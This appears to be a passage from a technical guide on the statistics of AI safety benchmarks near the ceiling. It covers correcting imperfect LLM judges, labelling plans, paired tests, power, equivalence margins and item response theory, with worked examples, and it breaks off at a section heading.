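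People could instead use the same number of human labels to measure the failure rate directly, without a judge. The paper works out when the corrected judge is more precise, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. For a judge with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, human labels alone are more precise at any failure rate below about 2.9%. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the corrected judge needs about five times as many human labels for the same precision. It would need the same number only if its false-alarm rate were about 0.36%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

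### Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

A developer may only need to show that a model fails less often than some limit, such as 1%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses an imperfect judge. The paper treats failure as the positive class, so its true and false positive rates are D and F.

The test first converts the limit L on the failure rate into a limit on the flagged rate, F + J × L. It then subtracts a safety margin:

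cutoff = F + J × L − 1.645 × √(variance of the flagged rate + L² × D(1 − D) ÷ b + (1 − L)² × F(1 − F) ÷ s)

The model passes if its flagged rate is below the cutoff. The factor 1.645 is meant to keep the chance of passing a model that is exactly at the limit to at most 5%. With fewer labels, the margin grows and the test becomes harder to pass.

For a limit of 1% and the usual judge, the converted limit is 2.88%. If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly and had 10,000 verdicts, the cutoff would be 2.6%, and a model with a flagged rate of 2.44% would pass. If the tester instead estimated the error rates from 200 safe responses and 50 failures, the cutoff would fall to 1.2%. Even a model that never fails would almost certainly not pass, because the judge would flag 2% of its responses on average.

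Feng and colleagues call the difference between these two situations the oracle gap and prove that it always exists when the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates. Closing the gap takes many labels. A model that truly fails 0.5% of the time would have an even chance of passing a test that used the judge and about 4,600 labelled safe responses, or one that used no judge and about 1,070 human labels.

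The researchers tested the method on toxic-comment and hate-speech datasets and on Alpaca-7B's responses to safety prompts. It kept the rate of wrongful passes near 5%, and with an accurate judge it passed acceptable models more often than a test based on human labels alone. But their main simulation used a failure-rate limit of 25%, far from the ceiling. They acknowledge that the guarantee relies on approximations that may be inaccurate when failures are rare or there are very few labels.

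### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general method from 2023, doesn't estimate D or F. The tester draws a random sample of the model's own responses for people to label, sees by how much the judge overstates the failure rate in that sample, and subtracts this amount from the judge's score on all the responses:

failure rate = flagged rate − (flagged rate in the sample − human failure rate in the sample)

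Suppose the judge flags 2.44% of all responses. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 27 and people find 6 failures. The judge overstates the rate by 2.1 points in the sample, so the PPI estimate is 0.34%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

failure rate = human failure rate in the sample + w × (flagged rate − flagged rate in the sample)

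The sample happened to contain slightly more flags than average, so it probably also contains slightly more failures. The weight w determines how far to lower the estimate. When there are many judge verdicts, the best weight is the chance that a flagged response is a failure minus the chance that an unflagged one is. Most flags are false near the ceiling, so the weight in the example is only 0.18, and the estimate falls from 0.6% to 0.55%.

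Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, given large random samples. They also prove that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be with pass/fail verdicts. Their variance formulas show how the benefit of using a judge disappears near the ceiling. The table gives how many randomly chosen human labels each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 human labels without a judge. It assumes 90% detection, 2% false alarms and unlimited judge verdicts.

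| True failure rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 250 | 208 | 200 |
| 5% | 629 | 501 | 386 |
| 1% | 2,650 | 2,070 | 726 |
| 0.5% | 5,180 | 4,020 | 838 |

At a 30% failure rate, combining the judge's scores with human labels makes each label five times as informative. At a 0.5% failure rate, even the best method reduces the number of human labels needed by only 16%, and the other two methods do much worse than using the human labels alone.

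Chen and colleagues' experiments support the ranking of the methods, but only at much higher failure rates than these. In their simulations, the rarer outcome made up at least 10% of cases. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. On Chatbot Arena votes, with 10% of the data labelled, 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

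To get a more accurate estimate from a small sample, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate p, D and F together, keeping D and F within ranges that are plausible given the human labels. In safety tests of Alpaca-7B, this cut the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group cut it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. If the ranges are wrong, the method introduces a small bias. They show that errors in F cause most of this bias when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.5%, an error in F adds 199 times as much bias as an equal error in D.

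### Reusing error rates for another model

Labelling a fresh sample for every new model is expensive, so testers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows this in principle, but PPI doesn't. Suppose people label responses from an older model that fails 5% of the time, and the judge flags 6.4% of them, which is 1.4 points too high. A new model fails 0.5% of the time, and the judge flags 2.44% of its responses. Reusing the PPI correction means subtracting 1.4 points from 2.44%, which gives a failure rate of about 1%, twice the true value. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.5%, provided that D and F are the same for both models.

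*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* defends this assumption by arguing that testers normally use the same judge and instructions throughout. But the assumption also requires the judge to react the same way to each model's style, and the evidence on apologies, explanations and refusal phrases makes that doubtful.

Fiedler derives the error that results when a tester corrects model A's score with error rates from model B. In terms of failures, it is

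error = [(1 − p) × (F for A − F for B) + p × (D for A − D for B)] ÷ J for B

where p is A's failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of A's safe responses and 2% of B's, A's corrected failure rate is about 1.1 points too high. The uncorrected gap would have been off by only 1 point, so the correction makes the comparison slightly worse. With shared error rates, the correction only divides the gap between the flagged rates by J, so it can't remove a difference in false alarms.

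Fiedler shows how bad this can get with a poor judge. On multiple-choice biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the answer key. Mistral Large, judging the models' reasoning without seeing their final answers, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Qwen put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value.

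Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and being wary of using the same error rates for models whose J values clearly differ. This check can miss serious errors. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero. The models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie. Comparing J is especially uninformative near the ceiling. If D and F are both one point higher for one model, J is the same for both models, but the shared correction still gets the gap wrong by about 1.1 points. Fiedler also recommends publishing both error rates, and near the ceiling the false-alarm rates are the ones to compare.

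Checking that the two models' false-alarm rates match takes many human labels. People would have to label about 7,800 safe responses from each model to estimate the difference between two rates of about 2% to within 0.44 points, the amount that could hide a doubling of the failure rate in the earlier example. With that many labels, the tester could measure the failure rates directly.

Error rates may also change with the material. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's errors on 164 pairs of peer-review comments and used them to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 compared two human reviewers, a kind of pair missing from the labelled set, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested". The detection rate of WildGuard, a safety classifier, differed widely between two studies. In *Identically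 Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), it caught at least 90.7% of the responses that people labelled as vulnerable for each of twelve models on adversarial prompts. Yang and colleagues measured a rate of 23.1% on disguised Chinese queries. The studies differ in language, prompts and labelling rules, so neither figure would be safe to use in a third setting.

### Which responses people should label

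Many safety tests are small enough for people to label every response. For larger tests, a random sample is a poor way to measure the judge's detection rate because it contains so few failures. If a model fails 0.5% of the time, 200 random responses contain one failure on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 1,000 contains about five. If the judge catches all five, the 95% interval for its detection rate still runs from 48% to 100%. Finding 50 failures would take about 10,000 labels.

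A better plan is to label every flagged response and a random sample of the unflagged ones. Each failure in the random sample then stands for several others. If the tester samples one unflagged response in ten, each failure found there counts as ten. The general formula is

failure rate = share flagged × failure rate among flagged + share unflagged × failure rate among unflagged

Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, the judge flags 244 of them, and people can label 1,000. They label all 244 flagged responses and find 45 real failures. They use the other 756 labels on a random sample of the 9,756 unflagged responses. Those 9,756 include 5 failures that the judge missed. Each failure found in the sample counts as 12.9 failures, because each sampled response represents 9,756/756 unflagged ones. The sample usually contains none of the missed failures, and the estimated failure rate is then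 0.45%. If it contains one, the estimate is 0.58%.

The standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for labelling 1,000 responses chosen at random. Random labelling would need several times as many labels to match that precision. For a second model that fails 1% of the time, the same plan gives a standard error of 0.11 points. The 95% margin of error on the gap between the two models is then about 0.27 points, compared with 0.72 for random labelling, so a half-point gap exceeds the margin only under this plan. These margins apply to the responses collected. A claim about new prompts needs a wider margin, though paired tests can reduce the extra uncertainty.

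The plan still estimates the judge's detection rate poorly. The true rate is 90%, but the estimate is 100% if the sample contains no missed failures and 78% if it contains one. The tester no longer needs this rate, though, because the formula uses human verdicts throughout. If the tester finds no failures among the 756, the judge may still have missed some. Had it missed 37, there would be a 5% chance of finding none, so a cautious upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.8%.

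The plan also doesn't reuse error rates from another model. If the judge raises more false alarms for one model, people have more flags to read, but the estimate stays unbiased. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about grouping outputs by an AI model's stated confidence. The confidence scores can be wrong and still be useful, because the estimate is valid as long as outputs are sampled randomly within each group and the groups are weighted by size.

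*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used simulations to test a related method, which stays valid even if the tester checks the results repeatedly and stops early. The researchers made the judges biased, then raised the correlation of their errors from 0.16 to 0.82, and then made all of them fail together on about 8% of cases. The method's error guarantee held each time, although bad judges made its estimates less efficient. It also needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

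A second judge can help choose which unflagged responses to read. If it had the same error rates as the first, it would flag about 200 of the 9,756 responses that the first judge passed. If the judges' misses were also independent, labelling all of those and a random 556 of the rest would lower the standard error from 0.08 to about 0.03 points. The real gain would usually be smaller because judges tend to miss the same failures.

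*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* used disagreements between two judges in this way. These disagreements made up 40% of the 1,200 human-labelled responses, and the researchers then weighted the results to represent the full set. The main judge's weighted accuracy was 88.0%, and its kappa with the human labels was 0.52, well below the 0.8 the researchers had predicted. Only 58% to 60% of its flags on adversarial prompts were correct. Without the weights, the figures would describe an unusually difficult set of responses. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also sampled extra disagreements, so it warns against reading the proportions in its 240 labelled responses as attack success rates.

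### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat human labels as correct, but people make mistakes too, and near the ceiling their false alarms matter most. If people wrongly mark 0.5% of safe responses as failures, a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% appears to fail about 1% of the time.

Weighting can magnify labelling mistakes. In the plan with 1,000 labels, suppose people wrongly mark 1% of safe responses as failures. This adds about two failures among the 199 false flags. It adds between seven and eight among the 756 unflagged responses, and each counts as 12.9 failures, so the estimated failure rate rises by almost one percentage point. A second person should therefore check every failure that the first finds among the unflagged responses. If the second person also errs 1% of the time, independently of the first, the added error falls to about 0.01 points.

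Labellers should not see the judge's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed it, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls the human labels towards the judge's. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and labellers are more likely to confirm its false alarms. Mixing flagged and unflagged responses in random order would also keep labellers from guessing the verdict. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* resolved 227 disagreements among its labellers before comparing any labels with the judge's, so the judge's verdicts could not influence how those disagreements were resolved.

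Some responses have no clear label. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters sorted the 240 responses into safe, harmful, and ambiguous or partial. After they discussed their disagreements, 108 were still in the ambiguous group. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the other 132 (78%), a figure that excludes the responses people found hardest. The share of ambiguous responses would be lower in an ordinary test, because this sample deliberately included difficult ones. But even a few are enough to matter when scores are near the ceiling, and statistical correction can't resolve how the rubric should treat partial answers.

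## Testing whether two high-scoring models differ

Even with a perfect grader, two equally safe models will often get different scores by chance. Most benchmark papers don't check whether chance could explain their gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals. It also found that 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but usually only in a disclaimer.

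### Intervals for very low failure rates

The usual 95% confidence interval for a failure rate r, measured on n items, is

r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

If the model fails no items, r and the square root are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies that the model can't fail. A model that truly fails 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of passing every item in a 100-item test, so the "95%" interval contains its true rate only 39% of the time.

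Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a much milder problem, with 92.5% of these intervals containing the true rate at 100 items. But they drew the true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so few of their simulated models were near the ceiling. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the items, also fails when a model passes all 100 items, because every resample then contains only passes.

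Two older methods work better. The Wilson interval calculates the random error from each candidate failure rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, it is

[r + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer. Its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

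| Failures | Normal interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.18% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 6 of 1,000 | 0.12% to 1.1% | 0.28% to 1.3% | 0.22% to 1.3% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the share of Wilson intervals containing the true value is usually within 2.5 percentage points of the intended 95%. But with a 0.5% failure rate and 100 items, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 91% of the time, and the exact interval 98.6%. Someone claiming that a model is safe should probably use the exact interval, even though it is slightly wider.

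When a model has no failures, the rule of three is a quick way to estimate the upper limit on its failure rate. A model with failure rate p passes all n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A model with no failures in 300 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both scored perfectly on the 100 items in SimpleSafetyTests, but either could still fail on up to about 3% of such requests.

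The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, while the table's intervals are two-sided and so reach slightly higher. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a two-sided upper limit of 2.60% for no failures in 140 trials, but a one-sided limit of about 7% for none in 40. The one-sided limit for the 140 trials would be 2.1%.

### Comparing two models on the same items

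Suppose models A and B respond to the same 1,000 items. A fails 6 and B fails 10, including 3 that A also fails.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 987 | 7 |
| A fails | 3 | 3 |

Items that both models pass or both fail don't show which model is safer, so the only evidence comes from the 10 discordant items, which one model passes and the other fails. If the models were equally safe, each discordant item would be as likely to favour A as B. McNemar's exact test treats these items as 10 coin tosses and calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 3 to 7. The chance of three or fewer heads is 176 ÷ 1,024, and doubling it to allow for either model being ahead gives p = 0.34, so equally safe models would show a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

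If two of the seven failures counted only against B are grading errors, the split becomes 3 against 5, and p rises to 0.73.

The exact test is somewhat cautious because a small number of coin tosses has few possible results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a split of 3 against 7, this gives p = 0.23, which is still far from significant.

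The exact version can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six discordant items, however many items the test has. If all five of five discordant items go against one model, p = 0.06. With ten, the split must be at least 9 to 1. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing fairness, calculated the true imbalance needed for an 80% chance of a significant result. With six discordant pairs, 96% would have to go the same way on average, and with twelve, 87%. *Qistas* increased one set of refusal tests from 30 pairs to 50 because the smaller set could detect so little.

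Pairing removes the variation that comes from items being hard for both models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends paired analysis wherever feasible. In the worked example, an unpaired comparison would need about 1.6 times as many items. The benefit would almost disappear if A and B failed on entirely different items.

To test whether two high-scoring models differ, a tester needs their item-by-item results. Published failure rates aren't enough, and neither is checking whether their separate confidence intervals overlap.

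### How many items a gap needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. If 70% of discordant items truly count against B, as in the worked example, a test needs about 47 discordant items to reach 80% power. At one discordant item per 100, that takes about 4,700 items in total. If two of B's failures are grading errors, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points, and detecting it with the same power would take about 15,000 items.

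Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, turns this calculation into a single number for each published gap. For pass/fail scores, the required number of items is

N* = 7.85 × (share of discordant items − gap²) ÷ gap²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The resolution ratio q is the actual number of items divided by N*, and Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1. In the worked example, this slightly different approximation gives an N* of about 4,900, so q is 0.20.

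Kotawala applied the ratio to two public leaderboards of general ability. On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between five small open models were unresolved, including all 7 with gaps of 2 points or less. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved. To check the formula, Kotawala repeatedly drew N* items from the real results of three pairs of models. The difference was significant under McNemar's test in 80% to 83% of the draws, close to the target.

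An unresolved gap can still be statistically significant. A result exactly at the 5% level has a q of only about 0.49, while q = 1 corresponds to p ≈ 0.005. For one pair of models, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions gave p = 0.049 with one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 with another, and q was about 0.5. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair, q adds no information to the p-value. It is easier to interpret, though, because a q of 0.2 means the benchmark's designers would need five times as many items to detect a gap of that size reliably.

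For planning a test, a designer can turn the formula round:

smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(share of discordant items ÷ items)

If two models are graded on 1,000 items and their grades differ on 1% of them (the discordant items), the smallest gap a test can detect with 80% power is 0.89 points. The gap can't exceed the share of discordant items, so nearly all of those items would have to count against the same model. With fewer than about 800 items, a test can't reach 80% power at this discordance even if every discordant item counts against the same model. HELM's SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, with 100 and 400 items, are both too small.

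The size of a gap alone is therefore a poor guide to the evidence for it. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a comparison of video question-answering methods, a gain of 3.0 points was stronger evidence of a difference than a gain of 3.5 on the same number of items, because the methods behind the smaller gain disagreed on far fewer items. Even small differences become clear with enough paired data. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) detected a 0.79-point drop in accuracy with a p-value of 0.00002.

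*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items, reports that the smallest gap it can detect among its top five fine-tuned systems is about 3.6 points at a strict 1% significance level, because those systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average. The largest gap among them is 2.8 points, which is below that limit. Each language has only about 26 items, and the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

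Misusing a power calculator can also lead to testing too few items. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools give half the required number of items if the user multiplies their output for one group by (1 − correlation) to account for pairing. The error is harmless when the gap between the models is large, but when the gap is small, it can make an undersized test seem large enough.

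### Related items and repeated responses

These calculations assume that the items are independent. Safety items often aren't, because many benchmarks disguise the same request in several ways. If a model knows how to refuse one version, it probably refuses the others too, so 1,000 prompts built from 100 requests provide less evidence than 1,000 separate requests. The standard adjustment multiplies the required number of items by the design effect:

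design effect = 1 + (items per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

The correlation here is between the differences in the two models' results on related items. If each request has ten versions and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 530 independent ones.

When Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions into their 14 subjects, the number of unresolved gaps between models rose from four to six out of nine. The fourth- and fifth-placed models were 6.6 points apart. Resolving that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after grouping by subject, because the lead came largely from particular subjects. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine gaps unresolved.

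This adjustment treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger set, so it makes sense for predicting results on new subjects but is too severe for a claim about more questions on the same 14. A safety tester must likewise decide whether to apply it to categories of harm, but should always treat different versions of one request as a cluster.

Repeated responses to the same item also form a cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran each model five times in each of 11 simulated environments for its main results. Treating the 55 runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. The benchmark instead resampled whole environments, keeping all five runs of each together. The resulting intervals for the 19 models all overlapped. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples clusters in the same way.

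McNemar's test needs a single verdict per model on each item. If each model answers each item several times, a tester can calculate each model's failure rate on each item, subtract one model's rate from the other's, and test whether the average difference across items is zero. This uses the extra responses without counting them as extra items.

You also can't learn much about any one item from a few runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) repeatedly gave AI agents the same workplace tasks and recorded when they caused damage. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the 95% interval for the damage rate still extended up to 36.9%. On another task, one model caused damage in 4 of 16 runs. If its true rate is 25%, a single run would miss the problem 75% of the time.

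Resampling clusters works poorly when there are few of them. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual clustered formula also gave intervals too narrow in small tests. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters contained the true value as often as intended at every test size they tried.

### Comparing many models at once

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally safe, and each pair had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 90%. The real chance is lower because the pairs share models and items, but it is still well above 5%.

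The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so 45 comparisons lower it from 0.05 to 0.0011. This level is very hard to reach near the ceiling, because McNemar's exact test needs at least 11 discordant items to reach it, even when all of them favour the same model. The test therefore could not separate a model with no failures from one with ten, however many items were used. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, correcting for 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved gaps from 11 to 14.

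Some corrections are less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method gives the same protection and never detects fewer differences. The Romano-Wolf method accounts for correlations between comparisons, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends it for tests with at least 30 items. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the differences declared significant, so it is more suitable for finding models to investigate further than for announcing which is safest.

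A first step can be to test whether any of the models differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does this with repeated-measures analysis of variance, which is equivalent to a paired t-test when there are two models.

Testers can also make fewer comparisons. A developer who only wants to know whether a new model is safer than its predecessor needs no correction, provided they chose that comparison before seeing the results. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of medical AI, takes this approach. Its plan names one main outcome in advance, the rate of unsafe overconfident responses, and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg correction only to secondary results.

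Leaderboards add a further problem because people check the results repeatedly as new models arrive. Kotawala also tried a test that stays valid however often people check, but it needed roughly twice as many items on MMLU-Pro.

### Showing that two models are equally safe

A p-value of 0.34 doesn't show that models A and B are equally safe. For paired pass/fail data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends the Bonett-Price interval. This method adds one imaginary discordant item in each direction before calculating the gap. In the example, the interval for B's failure rate minus A's runs from -0.28 to 1.08 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with equal safety, but also with B failing more than twice as often as A. A smaller test would be less likely to find a significant difference, so if a non-significant result counted as proof of equality,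 a developer could pass by using fewer items.

In an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference between the models. The test then checks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. The standard method uses two one-sided tests (TOST), and the models pass if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the data rule out the new model being worse than the old one by more than the margin. This is usually what matters for safety, because a much safer new model is not a problem.

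For A and B, the 90% interval for B's failure rate minus A's runs from −0.17 to 0.97 points. The models count as equivalent with a margin of 1 point but not with a margin of 0.5. A is non-inferior to B with a margin of 0.25 points, because the interval excludes A being more than 0.17 points worse.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined claims that compressed models, which use less memory, perform as well as the originals. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a numerical margin stated in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Singh also analysed 1,707 paired results from public evaluations. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those 145 they got different items right, and the differences cancelled out in the overall score.

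Singh gives a formula for the number of items an equivalence test needs when the models are truly equal:

items = 6.18 × share of discordant items ÷ margin²

This is correct for 80% power in a non-inferiority test. But an equivalence test must pass in both directions, and with this many items it has only about 60% power. Reaching 80% requires a constant of 8.56 instead of 6.18, so the item counts in Singh's tables should be nearly 40% higher. The table below uses the appropriate constant for each test and assumes 1% discordance.

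| Margin | Items for non-inferiority | Items for equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 620 | 860 |
| 0.5 points | 2,500 | 3,400 |
| 0.25 points | 9,900 | 13,700 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. If the new model is actually slightly worse, the test needs even more items. The first row is only a rough guide, because about six of the 620 items would be discordant, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable.

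The margin is how much additional harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. Whoever is accountable for releasing or approving the model needs to choose it before anyone sees the results, ideally with advice from people who would bear the harm. A developer who picks the margin alone has an incentive to make it wide.

The margin also has to suit the failure rate. If the old model fails 0.5% of the time, a margin of half a point allows the new one to fail twice as often. It can help to convert the margin into a number of responses. For illustration, Yu and colleagues assume that a medium-sized platform receives 3.6 million queries a year and that about 1% are attempts to get round its safeguards. If failure rates in the test matched those in use, a half-point margin would permit 180 more failures a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, which could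 range from rude jokes to working instructions for a weapon.

### Adding grading errors to the interval

All the intervals and tests so far assume that the verdicts are correct. Running them on a judge's raw verdicts can produce far too many false positives. In one simulation from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, a judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human labels, yet about 37% of tests, instead of the intended 5%, showed a difference where none existed.

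If a tester corrects the scores with a human-labelled sample, the interval must include the uncertainty in that correction. One way is to resample the test items and the labelled data together:

1. Draw a new set of test items at random from the original set, with replacement, keeping both models' verdicts on each item together. If items form clusters, draw whole clusters.
2. Draw a new labelled sample in the same way for each model. If the labelled responses come from the test itself, keep each human label attached to its item.
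3. Recalculate the judge's error rates, both corrected failure rates and the gap between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the interval.

If step 1 resampled only the items, it would treat the judge's error rates as known exactly. Suppose A and B truly fail 0.6% and 1.0% of the time, and the judge has the usual 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate. With a perfect grader and 1,000 items, the margin of error on the gap is about 0.7 points. With this judge, it is about 1.5 points if the tester resamples only the items, assuming the judge's false alarms on the two models are independent. If people labelled 200 safe responses from each model, resampling the labelled data as well widens the margin to about 3.5 points, almost nine times the true gap of 0.4 points.

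Using one labelled sample for both models would bring the margin back to about 1.5 points, but resampling can't show whether the judge grades both models the same way.

Resampling also fails when the labelled sample contains no mistakes of one kind. If the judge raised no false alarms on 50 safe responses, every resample will also contain none, so the estimated false-alarm rate will always be zero. A tester can avoid this by drawing each error rate from a Bayesian distribution in step 2. With no false alarms in 50 responses and a uniform prior, plausible rates would extend to about 7%.

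*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends labeling the same items for every model so that the correction can use paired differences. It also suggests at least 30 labels per model, which is too few near the ceiling because 30 random responses will usually contain no failures.

When only a few items are discordant, people can review every one. Suppose model A alone fails one item and model B alone fails nine, which gives p = 0.02. If two of B's nine failures are false alarms, the split becomes 1 against 7 and p rises to 0.07. Reviewers should check both models' responses without knowing which model wrote them, since correcting only B's failures would tilt the comparison in B's favour. They also need to read a sample of the items that both models passed, in case the judge missed a failure.

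## Modelling item difficulty

McNemar's test gives every discordant item the same weight, so complying with a request that almost every model refuses counts as much as complying with one that only half of them refuse. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, estimates how hard each item is and places the models on a common scale. It also explains why a test that is easy for strong models separates them poorly.

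### The two-parameter formula

The usual version of IRT for safety benchmarks gives the chance that a model passes an item as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's level and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the model passes half the time. The item's discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of a pass rises around that point. With a discrimination of 1.5, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 82% of the time, and a model four units above passes 99.75% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.3, a model four units above passes only 77% of the time.

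The scale has no natural zero or unit, so software typically sets the models' average level near 0 and the standard deviation near 1. A model's level therefore describes its position relative to the other models in the pool.

If every item has the same discrimination, this becomes the Rasch formula, and models rank in the same order as their raw scores. When discriminations differ, the estimated level depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items the model passed. Two models that each fail five items can then get different levels, because failing a highly discriminating item lowers the estimate more.

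### How much information an item gives

Fisher information measures how precisely a response pins down the model's level. For the two-parameter formula,

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

It peaks when the model has an even chance of passing. Information adds up across items, and

standard error of the level = 1 ÷ √(total information)

The table uses a discrimination of 1.5.

| How far the item's difficulty is below the model's level | Failure rate | Information | Items needed to equal one matched item |
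|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units (matched) | 50% | 0.56 | 1 |
| 1 unit | 18% | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| 2 units | 4.7% | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 3 units | 1.1% | 0.024 | 23 |
| 4 units | 0.25% | 0.0055 | 101 |

With a hundred items matched to the model's ability, the standard error is 0.13 units. If the items are four units too easy, it rises to 1.3, which is more than the standard deviation of the whole pool. Reaching 0.13 with such easy items would take about 10,000 of them.

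Suppose two models fail 0.5% and 1.0% of a set of easy items with this discrimination, which puts their levels 0.47 units apart. On items whose difficulty is midway between those levels, they would fail 41% and 59% of the time. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 4,700 of the easy items or about 130 of the harder ones. This calculation assumes that the same underlying level determines how a model does on both sets. That assumption needs checking, because a model that is better at refusing blunt requests may not be better at refusing subtle ones.

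### Shorter tests

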